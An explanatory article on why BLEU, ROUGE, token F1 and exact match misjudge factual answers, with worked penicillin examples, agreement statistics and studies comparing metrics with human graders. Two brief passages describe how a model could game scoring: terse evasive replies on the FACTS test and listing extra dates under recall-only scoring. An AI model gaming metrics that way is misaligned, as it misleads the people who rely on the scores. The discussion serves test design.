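# Why BLEU and ROUGE Fail for Factual Answers, and How Semantic Similarity and Factuality Measures Compare

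## What does it mean to score a factual answer, and how is a scoring method tested?

Automatic answer scoring uses a program, instead of a person, to judge how good a language model's answer to a question is. Developers depend on it because a test may have thousands of questions, and they rerun the test for every new version of a model. Usually the program compares the model's answer (the candidate answer) with a reference answer, which the makers of the test accept as correct. Overlap metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which come from machine translation and summarisation, count shared words. Embedding models turn each answer into a vector, a list of numbers, and the program measures how close the two vectors are. An entailment model classifies whether one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. A language-model judge is a language model prompted to grade answers. Claim checking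 splits the answer into single statements and looks for evidence for each.

The questions at issue are knowledge-intensive, a term that *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) uses for tasks that people could not reasonably do without an outside source of knowledge. The answers vary widely in length. *KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) gathers eleven such datasets over a single copy of Wikipedia. In FEVER, the answer is only a label for whether Wikipedia supports a claim, and in T-REx it is the name of a person, place or thing. Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google, takes a phrase copied from a page, while ELI5 requires a long explanation in free prose. A grader can mark a name or a year as right or wrong, but an explanation of several paragraphs may be only partly correct, with twenty-seven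 of its thirty statements right, for example.

A short example is enough to show most of the difficulties:

- Question: "Who discovered penicillin, and when?"
- Reference: "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928"
- Correct paraphrase: "It was found in 1928 by the bacteriologist Fleming"
- Wrong near-copy: "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1938"

The near-copy is wrong because one digit differs from the reference, while the paraphrase shares little of the reference's wording but still gives everything the question asked for.

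### Four properties behind one score

People take a single score to measure at least four different things. Similarity to the reference means likeness of wording or subject. Equivalence means that the candidate gives the same information as the reference in reply to the same question. Truth means that the answer matches the facts, whatever the reference says. Obedience to the task means that the answer does what the user asked, in content, form and length. An answer can have one of any two of these qualities without the other, even on the penicillin question.

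| Properties | Candidate answer | How they come apart |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity and equivalence | "It was found in 1928 by the bacteriologist Fleming" | Same information, mostly different words |
| Similarity and truth | "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1938" | Nearly the same words, false date |
| Similarity and obedience | "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928", when the user asked for at most five words | Identical to the reference, one word too long |
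| Equivalence and truth | "Fleming, 1938", when the test's makers mistyped the reference date as 1938 | Matches the reference, and false |
| Equivalence and obedience | "Fleming discovered it in 1928", when the user asked for a reply in French | Right information, wrong language |
| Truth and obedience | "Penicillin comes from a mould" | True, but no answer to the question |

Equivalence is the hardest of the four to define. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, set two conditions for a candidate to replace a reference. It must contain at least the relevant information in the reference, and it must not add misleading or excessive irrelevant information. The relation is therefore asymmetric, because a candidate that adds a useful detail can replace the reference but not the reverse. Equivalence also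 depends on the question. "Secondary school" is a good substitute for "secondary school teachers" if the question was what types of teachers are retiring, but a poor one if the question was who is retiring.

Longer answers make the properties even harder to separate. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) uses the example of a request for the purpose and key outcomes of the Apollo 11 mission. One candidate answer follows the reference closely but replaces the Moon with Mars. Another says only that the mission landed Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin on the Moon. This second answer contains nothing false, so a scorer that looked only for false statements would pass it, even though it leaves out the lunar samples, the experiments and the safe return.

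A reply can be true without doing what the user asked, and test designers have had to account for this. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a test in which a model must answer from a given document. A model could score well by writing short, evasive replies that the document fully supports, so the scoring also checks whether each reply addresses the request. A reply that fails this check counts as inaccurate, however well the document supports it. This keeps evasive replies from scoring well, but it again combines two properties in one score, support from the document and responsiveness to the request.

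### References and thresholds

A reference is one of many acceptable answers. In an example from Bulian and colleagues, the reference for a rise in sea level is "50–140 cm" and the candidate is "0.5–1.4 m", which is the same quantity. Test makers can reduce the problem by listing several references per question and having the program use the best match, but they cannot list every correct wording, especially for an explanation of several paragraphs.

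References also vary in quality, and a weak one can make a metric look worse than it is. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) surveys how researchers have validated such metrics. It cites a study of news summaries in which references by freelance writers replaced the original ones. One variant of ROUGE then followed human ratings of faithfulness more closely.

Most metrics produce a number, often between 0 and 1, so someone has to choose a threshold above which an answer counts as correct. Raising the threshold lets fewer wrong answers through but rejects more right ones, and no threshold is naturally the right one. A score of 0.8 from a word-counting metric is not on the same scale as a score of 0.8 from an embedding model, and neither means that the answer is 80% correct.

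### Testing a metric against human verdicts

To test a metric, researchers ask people to judge a sample of answers as correct or incorrect, run the metric on the same answers and compare the results. There are several statistics for this comparison, and they measure different things.

Three of them work on raw scores, before anyone sets a threshold:

- Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line.
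- Kendall's tau measures whether two scorings put things in the same order. It is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite order, if there are no ties.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Coin-tossing gives 0.5.

The others need yes-or-no verdicts:

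- Precision is the share of the answers the metric accepts that people also accept. Recall is the share of the answers people accept that the metric accepts too.
- Cohen's kappa is agreement corrected for luck: κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ the rate that chance alone would produce, given how often each side says "correct".
- The Matthews correlation coefficient is the Pearson correlation between two sets of yes-or-no verdicts. It is high only when the metric does well on correct and incorrect answers alike.

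*Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a language-model judge with human graders on answers to legal questions. The judge and the humans both marked 61.2% of answers correct and 27.1% incorrect, so raw agreement is 88.3%. The judge rejected 10.8% of answers that the humans accepted, and accepted 0.9% that they rejected. Precision is 61.2 / 62.1, or about 99%, and recall is 61.2 / 72.0, or 85%. The judge is therefore almost always right when it accepts an answer, but it is too strict. The same four figures give a kappa of about 0.74 and a Matthews coefficient of about 0.76, both well below what a reader might expect from 88% agreement.

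The correction for luck matters most when nearly all the answers are right. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are correct and a program marks every answer correct without reading it. It agrees with the human graders 90% of the time, but its kappa is 0. Real judges show a smaller gap between agreement and kappa. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human choice in 84.9% of untied cases on MT-Bench, a set of chat answers with human preferences, but its kappa was 0.51.

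Correlation also has a weakness, since it can be high even when a judge consistently scores too low or too high. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical judge that scores every answer about 0.3 points lower than people do. Its scores rise and fall with theirs, so its correlation with them is 0.95, but its kappa is only 0.45 because it keeps giving the wrong grade. This is a serious fault for an exam with a pass mark, so *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports kappa on the pass-or-fail decision alongside correlation.

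### Ranking systems and grading single answers

A metric can rank systems correctly even when it misjudges many of their individual answers. Suppose three systems each answer ten questions, and for each system the metric rejects four correct answers and accepts two wrong ones. Each system's score is then two below its true number of correct answers, so the ranking is correct even though the metric misjudged six of every ten answers.

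| System | Correct according to people | Correct according to the metric | Answers misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 6 of 10 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 6 of 10 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 6 of 10 |

The metric ranks the three systems perfectly, and Kendall's tau and the Pearson correlation between the two columns of totals are both 1. Yet it is wrong about 18 of the 30 answers, which is worse than tossing a coin, and its kappa is −0.15. The errors don't change the ranking because they are spread equally across the three systems and cancel out.

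Researchers accordingly distinguish two levels of correlation. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives the usual formulas. Let X and Y hold the scores that people and the metric give to the outputs of several systems on n questions, and let C be a correlation such as Pearson's. Then:

- sample level: r = (1/n) Σᵢ C(Xᵢ, Yᵢ), which correlates the scores within each question i and averages the results;
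- system level: r = C(X̄, Ȳ), which averages each system's scores over all questions first and correlates the averages.

The averaging in the second formula hides the misjudged answers. According to the survey by Oliva and colleagues, BLEU and ROUGE were both originally validated at the system level, so their good results were never evidence that either could grade a single answer.

The pattern in the invented table also occurs in practice. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had nine language models answer 400 trivia questions. One of their scoring methods is crude: it marks an answer correct if it contains one of the references as a string of characters. This method ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with a Spearman correlation (a Pearson correlation computed on ranks) of 0.99, but its chance-corrected agreement with people on single answers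 was only 0.64. The paper reports this statistic as Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, although one of its appendices gives Cohen's formula under Scott's name.

Rankings are not always safe. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, gave five language-model judges 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed only weakly with individual votes (kappa 0.30) but ranked the nine systems much as the voters did (tau 0.89, or 2 of 36 pairs in the wrong order). With GPT-6 Luna as judge, tau fell to 0.17, or 15 pairs in the wrong order. Luna also favoured Anthropic's systems far more than the voters did, and an error that helps only some systems does not cancel out. The votes record preference, not factual correctness, but errors affect both kinds of ranking in the same way.

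The other weak point is comparing systems that are all strong or nearly equal, where Oliva and colleagues report that metrics correlate less well with human judgments. Developers often care about these comparisons.

### Disagreement among human graders

All of these statistics use the human verdict as the correct answer, but people do not always agree on it. They nearly always agree on short trivia answers. In the study by Thakur and colleagues, graders matched the majority vote 98.5% of the time. For the subtler question of equivalence, Bulian and colleagues found that two randomly chosen ratings of the same answer agreed 92% of the time. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people rated the correctness of 43 answers from a university policy assistant on a scale from 0 to 2, and they were unanimous on 55.8% of them. The sample is small, and many of the disagreements were between adjacent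 scores.

Long reports are even harder to score. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked experts which of several research reports they preferred and found 55% agreement. Annotators also disagree about whether a passage holds enough evidence to answer a question. Petroni and colleagues measured their agreement at a kappa of 0.3 for Natural Questions and 0.1 for the long explanations in ELI5.

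Graders disagree partly because of carelessness and partly because their instructions differ. Suppose a model answers the penicillin question correctly and adds that Fleming worked at St Mary's Hospital in London and shared the 1945 Nobel Prize with Florey and Chain. Thakur and colleagues told their graders to accept extra information as long as it was not wrong. Bulian and colleagues' rules exclude too much superfluous information, so a rater who applied them strictly could reject the same answer.

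Human disagreement limits how well any metric can appear to perform. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built on Brazilian university entrance exams, treats the agreement between its two human reviewers, a kappa of 0.82, as the practical ceiling for an automatic judge. A program that copied all of one reviewer's verdicts would score only 0.82 against the other. The judge in *BLUEX v2* scored 0.69 against one reviewer and 0.64 against the other, and these scores should be compared with 0.82 rather than a perfect 1. However, a judge that tends towards the majority view can agree with each person more than they agree with one another. Han and colleagues found a few such judges, the best of which reached an average kappa of 0.813 with the human graders, who averaged 0.801 with one another.

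## How do BLEU, ROUGE and token F1 compute a score, and why does a wrong fact cost so little?

Researchers designed BLEU, ROUGE and token F1 for tasks other than checking facts. Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM published BLEU in 2002 for machine translation. They wanted one score for a whole test set that was easy enough to recompute after every change to a system. Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE in 2004 for summaries, where the main concern is how much of a human-written summary the automatic one covers. Exact match and token F1 are the two measures used to score answers in *SQuAD* (2016), a collection of more than 100,000 questions whose answers are short phrases from Wikipedia articles.

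The formulas also use precision and recall, but for words instead of verdicts. Precision is the share of the candidate's words that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that match the candidate.

### The formulas

BLEU is a precision score. The program takes every run of one, two, three and four words in the candidate (unigrams, bigrams, trigrams and 4-grams) and checks whether a reference contains the same run. It also clips the counts, so that a run cannot match more often than it occurs in any one reference. Without clipping, the candidate "the the the the the the the" would match "the cat is on the mat" on seven words out of seven. With clipping it matches on two out of seven. For runs of k words:

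- pₖ = clipped matches / all k-word runs in the candidates
- BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r
- BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is the brevity penalty, c is the total length of the candidates, and r is the total length of the references, counting only the reference closest in length to each candidate. Precision alone would favour very short candidates, since the single word "Fleming" has perfect unigram precision. If a candidate is half as long as its reference, the penalty multiplies its score by e^(−1), or 0.37. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, call the penalty a stop-gap for BLEU's lack of a recall measure. Recall is hard to define when there are several references, because a good translation uses only one of the alternative wordings.

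ROUGE started from recall. ROUGE-N divides the matching N-word runs by all the N-word runs in the references, so ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs. ROUGE-L works with the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that list has L words, the reference m words and the candidate n words, then:

- recall = L/m
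- precision = L/n
- ROUGE-L F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2L / (m + n)

Lin's ROUGE-L formula includes a weight that can favour recall. One common choice is the F1 version, which weights precision and recall equally. Papers that report "ROUGE-L" without saying which version they used omit a detail that matters a good deal for long answers.

Exact match and token F1 are simpler. As *SQuAD* defines them, both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and standard software also ignores capitals. Exact match is 1 if the candidate is then identical to any of the references and 0 otherwise. Token F1 treats each answer as an unordered bag of words. If the two bags share S words, then:

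- token F1 = 2S / (m + n)

Token F1 uses the ROUGE-L formula without the requirement on word order. When a question has several references, the program keeps the best score. It then averages the scores over all questions.

Exact match and token F1 are strict even on the short phrases they were meant for. Every question in the *SQuAD* test set has at least three human answers, so one can be scored as a candidate with the others as references. These human candidates got 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on token F1. Most mismatches occurred because people included or dropped an unimportant phrase, as in "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough", which has a token F1 of 0.67. On the development set, human F1 was 93.9% for dates but 84.5% for clauses, which can be worded in more ways.

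### The penicillin answers, worked through

The reference in the earlier example is "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928", with six words. The wrong near-copy has 1938 in place of 1928. Five of its six words match, as do four of its five bigrams, three of its four trigrams and two of its three 4-grams. The lengths are equal, so there is no brevity penalty:

BLEU-4 = (5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3)^(1/4) = (1/3)^(1/4) = 0.76

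For ROUGE-L, the longest common subsequence is the first five words, and the F1 is 10/12, or 0.83.

The correct paraphrase, "It was found in 1928 by the bacteriologist Fleming", has nine words. Three of them ("in", "1928" and "Fleming") match the reference, as does one bigram, "in 1928". No trigram or 4-gram matches. BLEU multiplies the four precisions, so a single zero makes the score zero. The longest common subsequence is only "in 1928", because "Fleming" comes before the date in the reference and after it in the paraphrase. ROUGE-L F1 is therefore 4/15, or 0.27.

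| Score | Wrong near-copy | Correct paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Token F1 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| ROUGE-2 recall | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.76 | 0 |

Exact match rejects both answers, and every other score ranks the incorrect near-copy above the correct paraphrase. No threshold can fix this, because any threshold low enough to accept the paraphrase also accepts the near-copy.

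The BLEU score of zero comes partly from misusing the metric, which was designed to add up the counts over a whole test set before multiplying. If the two penicillin answers made up such a set, the totals would be 8 of 15 words, 5 of 13 bigrams, 3 of 11 trigrams and 2 of 9 4-grams, for a BLEU of 0.33. Banerjee and Lavie (2005) warn in *METEOR* that BLEU can be meaningless for a single sentence. The problem is worse for short factual answers. "Alexander Fleming" has no trigrams, so the BLEU-4 formula is undefined even when the candidate and the reference are identical.

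Misuse does not explain the rest of the table, because ROUGE-L and token F1 work well on single sentences and still score the false date higher. They do so for three separate reasons.

### Every word has the same weight

The formulas don't account for how much a word matters. If a candidate copies an m-word reference but gets one word wrong, its unigram precision is (m − 1)/m, whichever word that is. ROUGE-L F1 and token F1 have the same value if the answer contains no articles, which token F1 drops. A wrong one-word answer, such as an incorrect year in place of "1938", correctly scores 0, which is why token F1 works reasonably well on names and dates. With one wrong word, a two-word answer scores 0.5 and a six-word answer scores 0.83.

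BLEU also depends on the position of the wrong word. The last word of an m-word sentence belongs to only one n-gram of each length, so changing it leaves precisions of (m − 1)/m, (m − 2)/(m − 1), (m − 3)/(m − 2) and (m − 4)/(m − 3). Most terms cancel when these are multiplied, giving a BLEU-4 of (1 − 4/m)^(1/4). A word in the middle belongs to up to four different 4-grams, and changing it breaks all of them, which lowers the score more.

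| Words in the answer | Unigram precision | BLEU-4, last word wrong | BLEU-4, middle word wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

In all three metrics, the penalty for one wrong word shrinks as the answer gets longer. A false date in a hundred-word answer lowers unigram precision by only one percentage point, but it misleads a reader who needs the date as badly as it would in a short answer. The same is true of a database query, where a wrong column name is one token among many.

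Position has nothing to do with importance, and the results can be perverse. Each of these candidates differs from the penicillin reference by one word:

| Candidate | Correct? | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1938" | No | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| "Alexander Bell discovered penicillin in 1928" | No | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin during 1928" | Yes | 0.54 | 0.83 |
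| "Alexander Fleming found penicillin in 1928" | Yes | 0 | 0.83 |

ROUGE-L gives all four sentences the same score. BLEU ranks the one with the false date highest and gives zero to the one with "found", because every 4-gram in a six-word sentence includes the third word. An extra word can lower a score even less than a changed one. "Alexander Fleming never discovered penicillin in 1928" contains the whole reference in order, so its ROUGE-L F1 is 12/13, or 0.92.

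Babych and Hartley (2004), in *Extending the BLEU MT Evaluation Method with Frequency Weightings*, objected that BLEU does not account for which words matter, although human readers care more about correct names and events than about correct prepositions. Callison-Burch and colleagues add that BLEU penalizes a translation no more for leaving out a content word than for leaving out a function word such as "the" or "of".

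Overlap metrics can reward a correct number, but they give it no more credit than a matching heading. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asked for the world population in 2000, once in Ukrainian and once in English. One answer gave 6.1 billion, as the reference did, and scored 0.18 on BLEU. Another gave 6.955 billion in its English half and scored 0.10. The correct figure contributed to the higher score, but so did the headings "Ukrainian" and "English", which also matched the reference.

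### Other words and other orders earn nothing

When a reference says "found", a program that compares strings gives "discovered" no more credit than "giraffe". BLEU counts a synonym only if one of the references uses it. Callison-Burch and colleagues illustrate this with a news translation in which "when" and "taken" matched nothing in the four references. Replacing them with "black" and "helicopters" would leave the BLEU score unchanged.

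The same paper gives an example from a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English systems. The reference reported that Iran's foreign minister, Kharazi, would boycott a conference after the King of Jordan accused Iran of "meddling" in Iraq. One system's translation said that he "will not attend" and used "interfering" instead of "meddling". Another system's translation was garbled and never said that he would stay away. The garbled version matched 27 single words, 20 bigrams, 15 trigrams and ten 4-grams, and the good one matched 24, 19, 15 and 12. The good translation got no credit for the most important fact, that Kharazi would stay away, because its wording differed from the reference's. The counts are close, but two human judges gave the garbled version 3 and 2 out of 5 for how much of the meaning it kept, and the good version 5 and 4.

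Names and numbers cause the same trouble in factual answers, where they are often all that the question asks for. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) lists "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and "B. R. Ambedkar" as equivalent answers, though they share only one token in three. "S-block" and "s block" share none, because the standard clean-up deletes the hyphen and joins the two parts into one word.

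BLEU and ROUGE-L depend on word order, but token F1 ignores it. "In 1928 Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin" is correct and contains exactly the six words of the reference. Moving the date to the front breaks one bigram, two trigrams and two 4-grams, so BLEU-4 falls to (1 × 4/5 × 2/4 × 1/3)^(1/4), or 0.60. The longest common subsequence is now the four words from "Alexander" to "penicillin", so ROUGE-L F1 is 0.67. Both scores are lower than those of the answer with the false date. Token F1 is 1.0, which is right here, but it is also 1.0 for "Napoleon defeated Wellington" when the reference is "Wellington defeated Napoleon".

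BLEU is both too strict and too lax about word order. Where two neighbouring words in the candidate don't match a bigram in the reference, the pieces on either side can be swapped without lowering the score. Callison-Burch and colleagues show that a candidate of k words with b matching bigrams has at least (k − b)! arrangements with the same or a similar score. Their 18-word example has ten matching bigrams, so it has at least 8! = 40,320 such arrangements, nearly all of them nonsense. For some longer translations in the same evaluation, the number exceeded 10⁷³. The number falls as the candidate gets closer to the reference. The penicillin near-copy has six words and four matching bigrams, which gives only two arrangements, so for good short answers the strictness matters far more than the laxity.

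### Extra words dilute the score

Suppose a candidate contains the m-word reference word for word and adds other material, for a total of n words. The common subsequence is the whole reference, so L = m. Recall is 1, precision is m/n, and:

ROUGE-L F1 = 2m / (m + n)

Added words lower the score even when they are true and useful. A model might answer the penicillin question with the reference sentence and then add "He worked at St Mary's Hospital in London and shared the 1945 Nobel Prize with Florey and Chain". The ROUGE-L F1 of this 24-word answer is 12/30, or 0.40, less than half the score of the six-word answer with the false date. BLEU-4 is lower still, at 0.19, because the extra words reduce the precision for word sequences of every length.

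Some published studies use 0.3 as the threshold for accepting an answer. The score falls below that when 2m < 0.3(m + n), or when n is more than about 5.7 times m. With the six-word reference, this happens once the answer reaches 35 words, a normal length for a chatbot's reply. With a one-word reference, it happens at six words. If the question is only when Fleming discovered penicillin and the reference is "1928", the full sentence "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928" scores 2/7, or 0.29, and fails. Token F1 behaves the same way. Kamalloo and colleagues observe that language models make word matching harder because their answers are longer than those of earlier systems. One of their examples is "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995", which has a token F1 of 0.25 against the reference "1995".

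Dilution also reduces the effect of a wrong fact on the score. Since ROUGE-L F1 is 2L/(m + n), each matching word adds 2/(m + n). A correct date adds 0.17 in the six-word answers but only 0.07 in the 24-word version, which scores 0.40 with the true date and 0.33 with the false one. A program with a threshold of 0.3 would therefore accept the long answer that dates the discovery to 1938 and reject the correct paraphrase, which scores 0.27.

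An overlong reference has much the same effect as an overlong answer. Chang and colleagues had several language models write references for chat questions and measured how often BLEU picked the answer that users had preferred. With references by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were 4.5 times as long as the answers, BLEU agreed with users 69.5% of the time. With references by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were 1.6 times as long, it agreed more than 72% of the time. Across the models that wrote references, the difference in length between references and answers had a correlation of −0.78 with agreement. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the many unmatched n-grams in long texts, which obscure the differences between good and bad answers.

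A correct answer can also score lower because it is short. "Fleming in 1928" fully answers the question, but it contains only three of the six reference words, so its ROUGE-L F1 is 0.67. An answer that also repeated the wording of the question would have scored higher.

### What the usual remedies repair

Writing several references is the oldest way to handle synonyms and differences in word order, and Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU with it in mind. Adding "It was found in 1928 by Alexander Fleming" as another reference raises the correct paraphrase's ROUGE-L F1 from 0.27 to 0.82 and its BLEU-4 from 0 to 0.61. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, BLEU's agreement with users also rose as the number of references increased from one to five, reaching 74.2%, compared with 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer. These users, too, were voting for the answer they preferred, which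 may not have been the correct one.

Adding references still leaves every word with equal weight, and each new reference can let new wrong answers score well. "It was found in 1938 by Alexander Fleming" now nearly matches one of the references and scores 0.88, more than the correct paraphrase. BLEU can also combine matches from different references when scoring a single translation. Callison-Burch and colleagues point out that a translation can get credit for both "carry" and "take" when the original had a single verb, and that this becomes more likely with every reference added.

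Alias lists apply the same idea with less work. A program looks up the reference in a knowledge base and accepts any other name listed there, so "B. R. Ambedkar" counts as much as the full name. This works for well-known people and places, but Kamalloo and colleagues note that knowledge bases rarely list numbers or common phrases, and that the reference may be spelled differently from its entry. Alias lists also don't help with full-sentence answers, where more than the name can vary.

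Stemming cuts off word endings so that "discovers" matches "discovered". This solves a small part of the synonym problem, but it doesn't change the penicillin paraphrase's score because none of the unmatched words share a stem. Banerjee and Lavie built METEOR to match identical words first, then stems, then dictionary synonyms. It combines precision with a heavily weighted recall and penalizes scattered matches. If its dictionary pairs "found" with "discovered", METEOR gives the correct paraphrase 0.50, well above the paraphrase's ROUGE-L score, but it still gives the wrong near-copy 0.83.

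Smoothing addresses none of the three problems. It only keeps a single zero match count from making the whole BLEU score zero. *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* (Chen and Cherry, 2014) compares several methods. One replaces a count of zero matches with a small number such as 0.1, which gives the penicillin paraphrase a score of 0.06. Another adds 1 to the top and bottom of every fraction, which gives the paraphrase 0.20 and raises the near-copy from 0.76 to 0.81. The near-copy still scores higher under both methods, but the paraphrase's score varies so much that a sentence-level BLEU score means little unless its user says which smoothing method produced it.

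An obvious way to keep extra words from diluting the score is to drop precision and report only recall. An answer that contains the reference word for word then scores 1 at any length. But "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 or 1938" also scores 1 despite offering a wrong date, and a model could raise its score by listing more dates. The containment check that Thakur and colleagues used on trivia answers has the same strength and weakness. If the test allows it, asking the model for a short answer is safer because it removes the extra words.

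Only weighting the words addresses the problem of equal weights directly. Babych and Hartley borrowed a formula from search engines, called tf.idf, which gives a word more weight if it is frequent in the text at hand and rare elsewhere:

weight = (1 + log tf) × log(N / df)

Here tf is how many times the word occurs in the text, N is the number of texts in the collection, and df is how many of those texts contain the word. In one of their examples, two translations of a French sentence about company heads under investigation match the same number of reference words, so each has a recall of 0.65. One matches "heads" and "confrontation", while the other matches "case" and "had". After weighting, their recalls are 0.53 and 0.42, with the better translation scoring higher. Weighted recall also followed human ratings of meaning more closely than BLEU did, although the correlation was not statistically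 significant with only four systems to compare. A later version of METEOR also separates content words from function words (Denkowski and Lavie, 2011).

Frequency weights would not have fixed the scores for the penicillin question. In a collection of 100 texts, a word that occurs in only one text has a weight of 4.6, and a word that occurs in all of them has a weight of 0. Suppose "in" occurs in every text and the other five words of the reference each occur in only one. The near-copy then has a weighted recall of 4/5, or 0.80, close to its unweighted 0.83. The correct paraphrase falls from 0.50 to 0.40 because it loses the credit for "in". The weights separate content words from function words, but they give the date no more importance than the other four content words, even though the user asked for it. Excluding the words already in the question, "discovered" and "penicillin", would at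 least give both answers the same score of 2/3, since the near-copy would lack only the right year and the paraphrase only Fleming's first name.

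## How well do overlap scores agree with human verdicts?

The penicillin answers are invented, so they show how overlap scores can go wrong but not how often they do with real answers. Measuring that requires comparing the scores with human verdicts, and the findings conflict. Tests between 2021 and 2023, on systems that are now obsolete, found that ROUGE-L barely distinguished good long answers from nonsense and that exact match marked most of a language model's correct short answers as wrong. Later work also found serious errors in ROUGE's scoring of short answers. But in two other settings, BLEU and ROUGE agreed with human verdicts almost as closely as large language models did.

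### Copied questions and random answers

ELI5 is a dataset of questions and long answers from Reddit. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) reached the top of its public leaderboard, which measured answer quality with ROUGE-L. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, they then tested how meaningful that score was by entering two fake systems. One repeated the question five times, and the other returned a random answer from the training data, which a Reddit user had written for a different question.

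| Answer | ROUGE-L, validation set | ROUGE-L, test set |
|---|---|---|
| Random training answer | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| Question copied five times | 20.0 | 16.9 |
| RAG | 16.1 | 14.1 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 | 23.2 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 | not available |

The scores are on a scale from 0 to 100. On the test set, both fake systems beat RAG, which Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020. Copying the question also came within half a point of BART + DPR, another system that looks up Wikipedia passages before it answers.

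On ELI5, the leading system scored 24.4 and human answers scored 21.2. The human score came from comparing the longest of each question's roughly 12 reference answers with the others. But when Krishna and colleagues showed volunteers both answers in random order, the volunteers preferred the human answer in 68% of 203 comparisons and the system's answer in 14%, and called the rest ties. Most of the volunteers were computer science students who found it hard to check technical answers in other fields, so their votes are better evidence of coherence than of accuracy. Several said that one of the two answers eventually drifted off topic.

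Length explains part of this. Extra words lower ROUGE-L when the reference is a short phrase, but ELI5 references are paragraphs, and a longer answer has more chances to match them. This is why the fake system copied the question five times instead of once. The leading system wrote 187 words on average, and its score fell when Krishna and colleagues cut its answers short. The other cause is that open questions such as "What causes traffic?" have many good answers with few words in common. Random answers scored 16.2 on the validation set, and even the best-matching pair of human answers to a question averaged only 26.2, so only about ten points separate irrelevant answers from good ones.

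### Exact match against human graders

Short answers should be easier to score, since there are fewer ways to write a name or a date. Kamalloo and colleagues tested this on 301 questions from NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions in which a system gets the question without the Wikipedia page that answers it. They collected answers from 12 systems, ten of which looked up passages in Wikipedia and gave short answers. The other two used InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI language model, to answer without looking anything up. One had no examples in its prompt and the other had 64.

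Two of the researchers graded all 1,490 distinct answers. They could use a search engine but did not know which system had written each answer. They disagreed on 13.6% of the answers, and a third person settled those cases.

| System | Exact match (%) | Token F1 (%) | Correct according to people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6 | 27.5 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9 | 50.5 | 75.8 |
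| DPR | 45.9 | 52.3 | 58.8 |
| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 61.2 | 73.1 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 62.6 | 73.1 |

Exact match ranked InstructGPT with examples eleventh of 12 systems, while human judges ranked it first. Across all the systems, Kendall's tau between exact match and the human verdicts was only 0.23. Token F1 did a little better, at 0.37.

The two InstructGPT versions account for most of the ranking errors. Exact match puts 24 of the 66 pairs of systems in the wrong order, and 17 of those 24 pairs include InstructGPT. When both versions are removed, tau for the other ten systems rises to 0.66. Exact match underestimated the accuracy of each of those ten by 13 to 22 percentage points, and these errors were similar enough to leave much of the ranking intact. It underestimated the accuracy of InstructGPT without examples by 59 points because that model answered in sentences.

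Kamalloo and colleagues also sorted the 493 correct answers that exact match had missed:

| Reason for the miss | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, different wording | 50.3% | "a virtual reality simulator" and "a virtual reality world" |
| List question with incomplete references | 20.6% | The US Postal Service as an example of a government monopoly |
| Different level of detail | 15.0% | "1960" and "July 4, 1960" |
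| Ambiguous question or wrong reference | 14% | "K'iche" as the reference for Mexico's largest ethnic group, where the correct answer is "Mestizos" |

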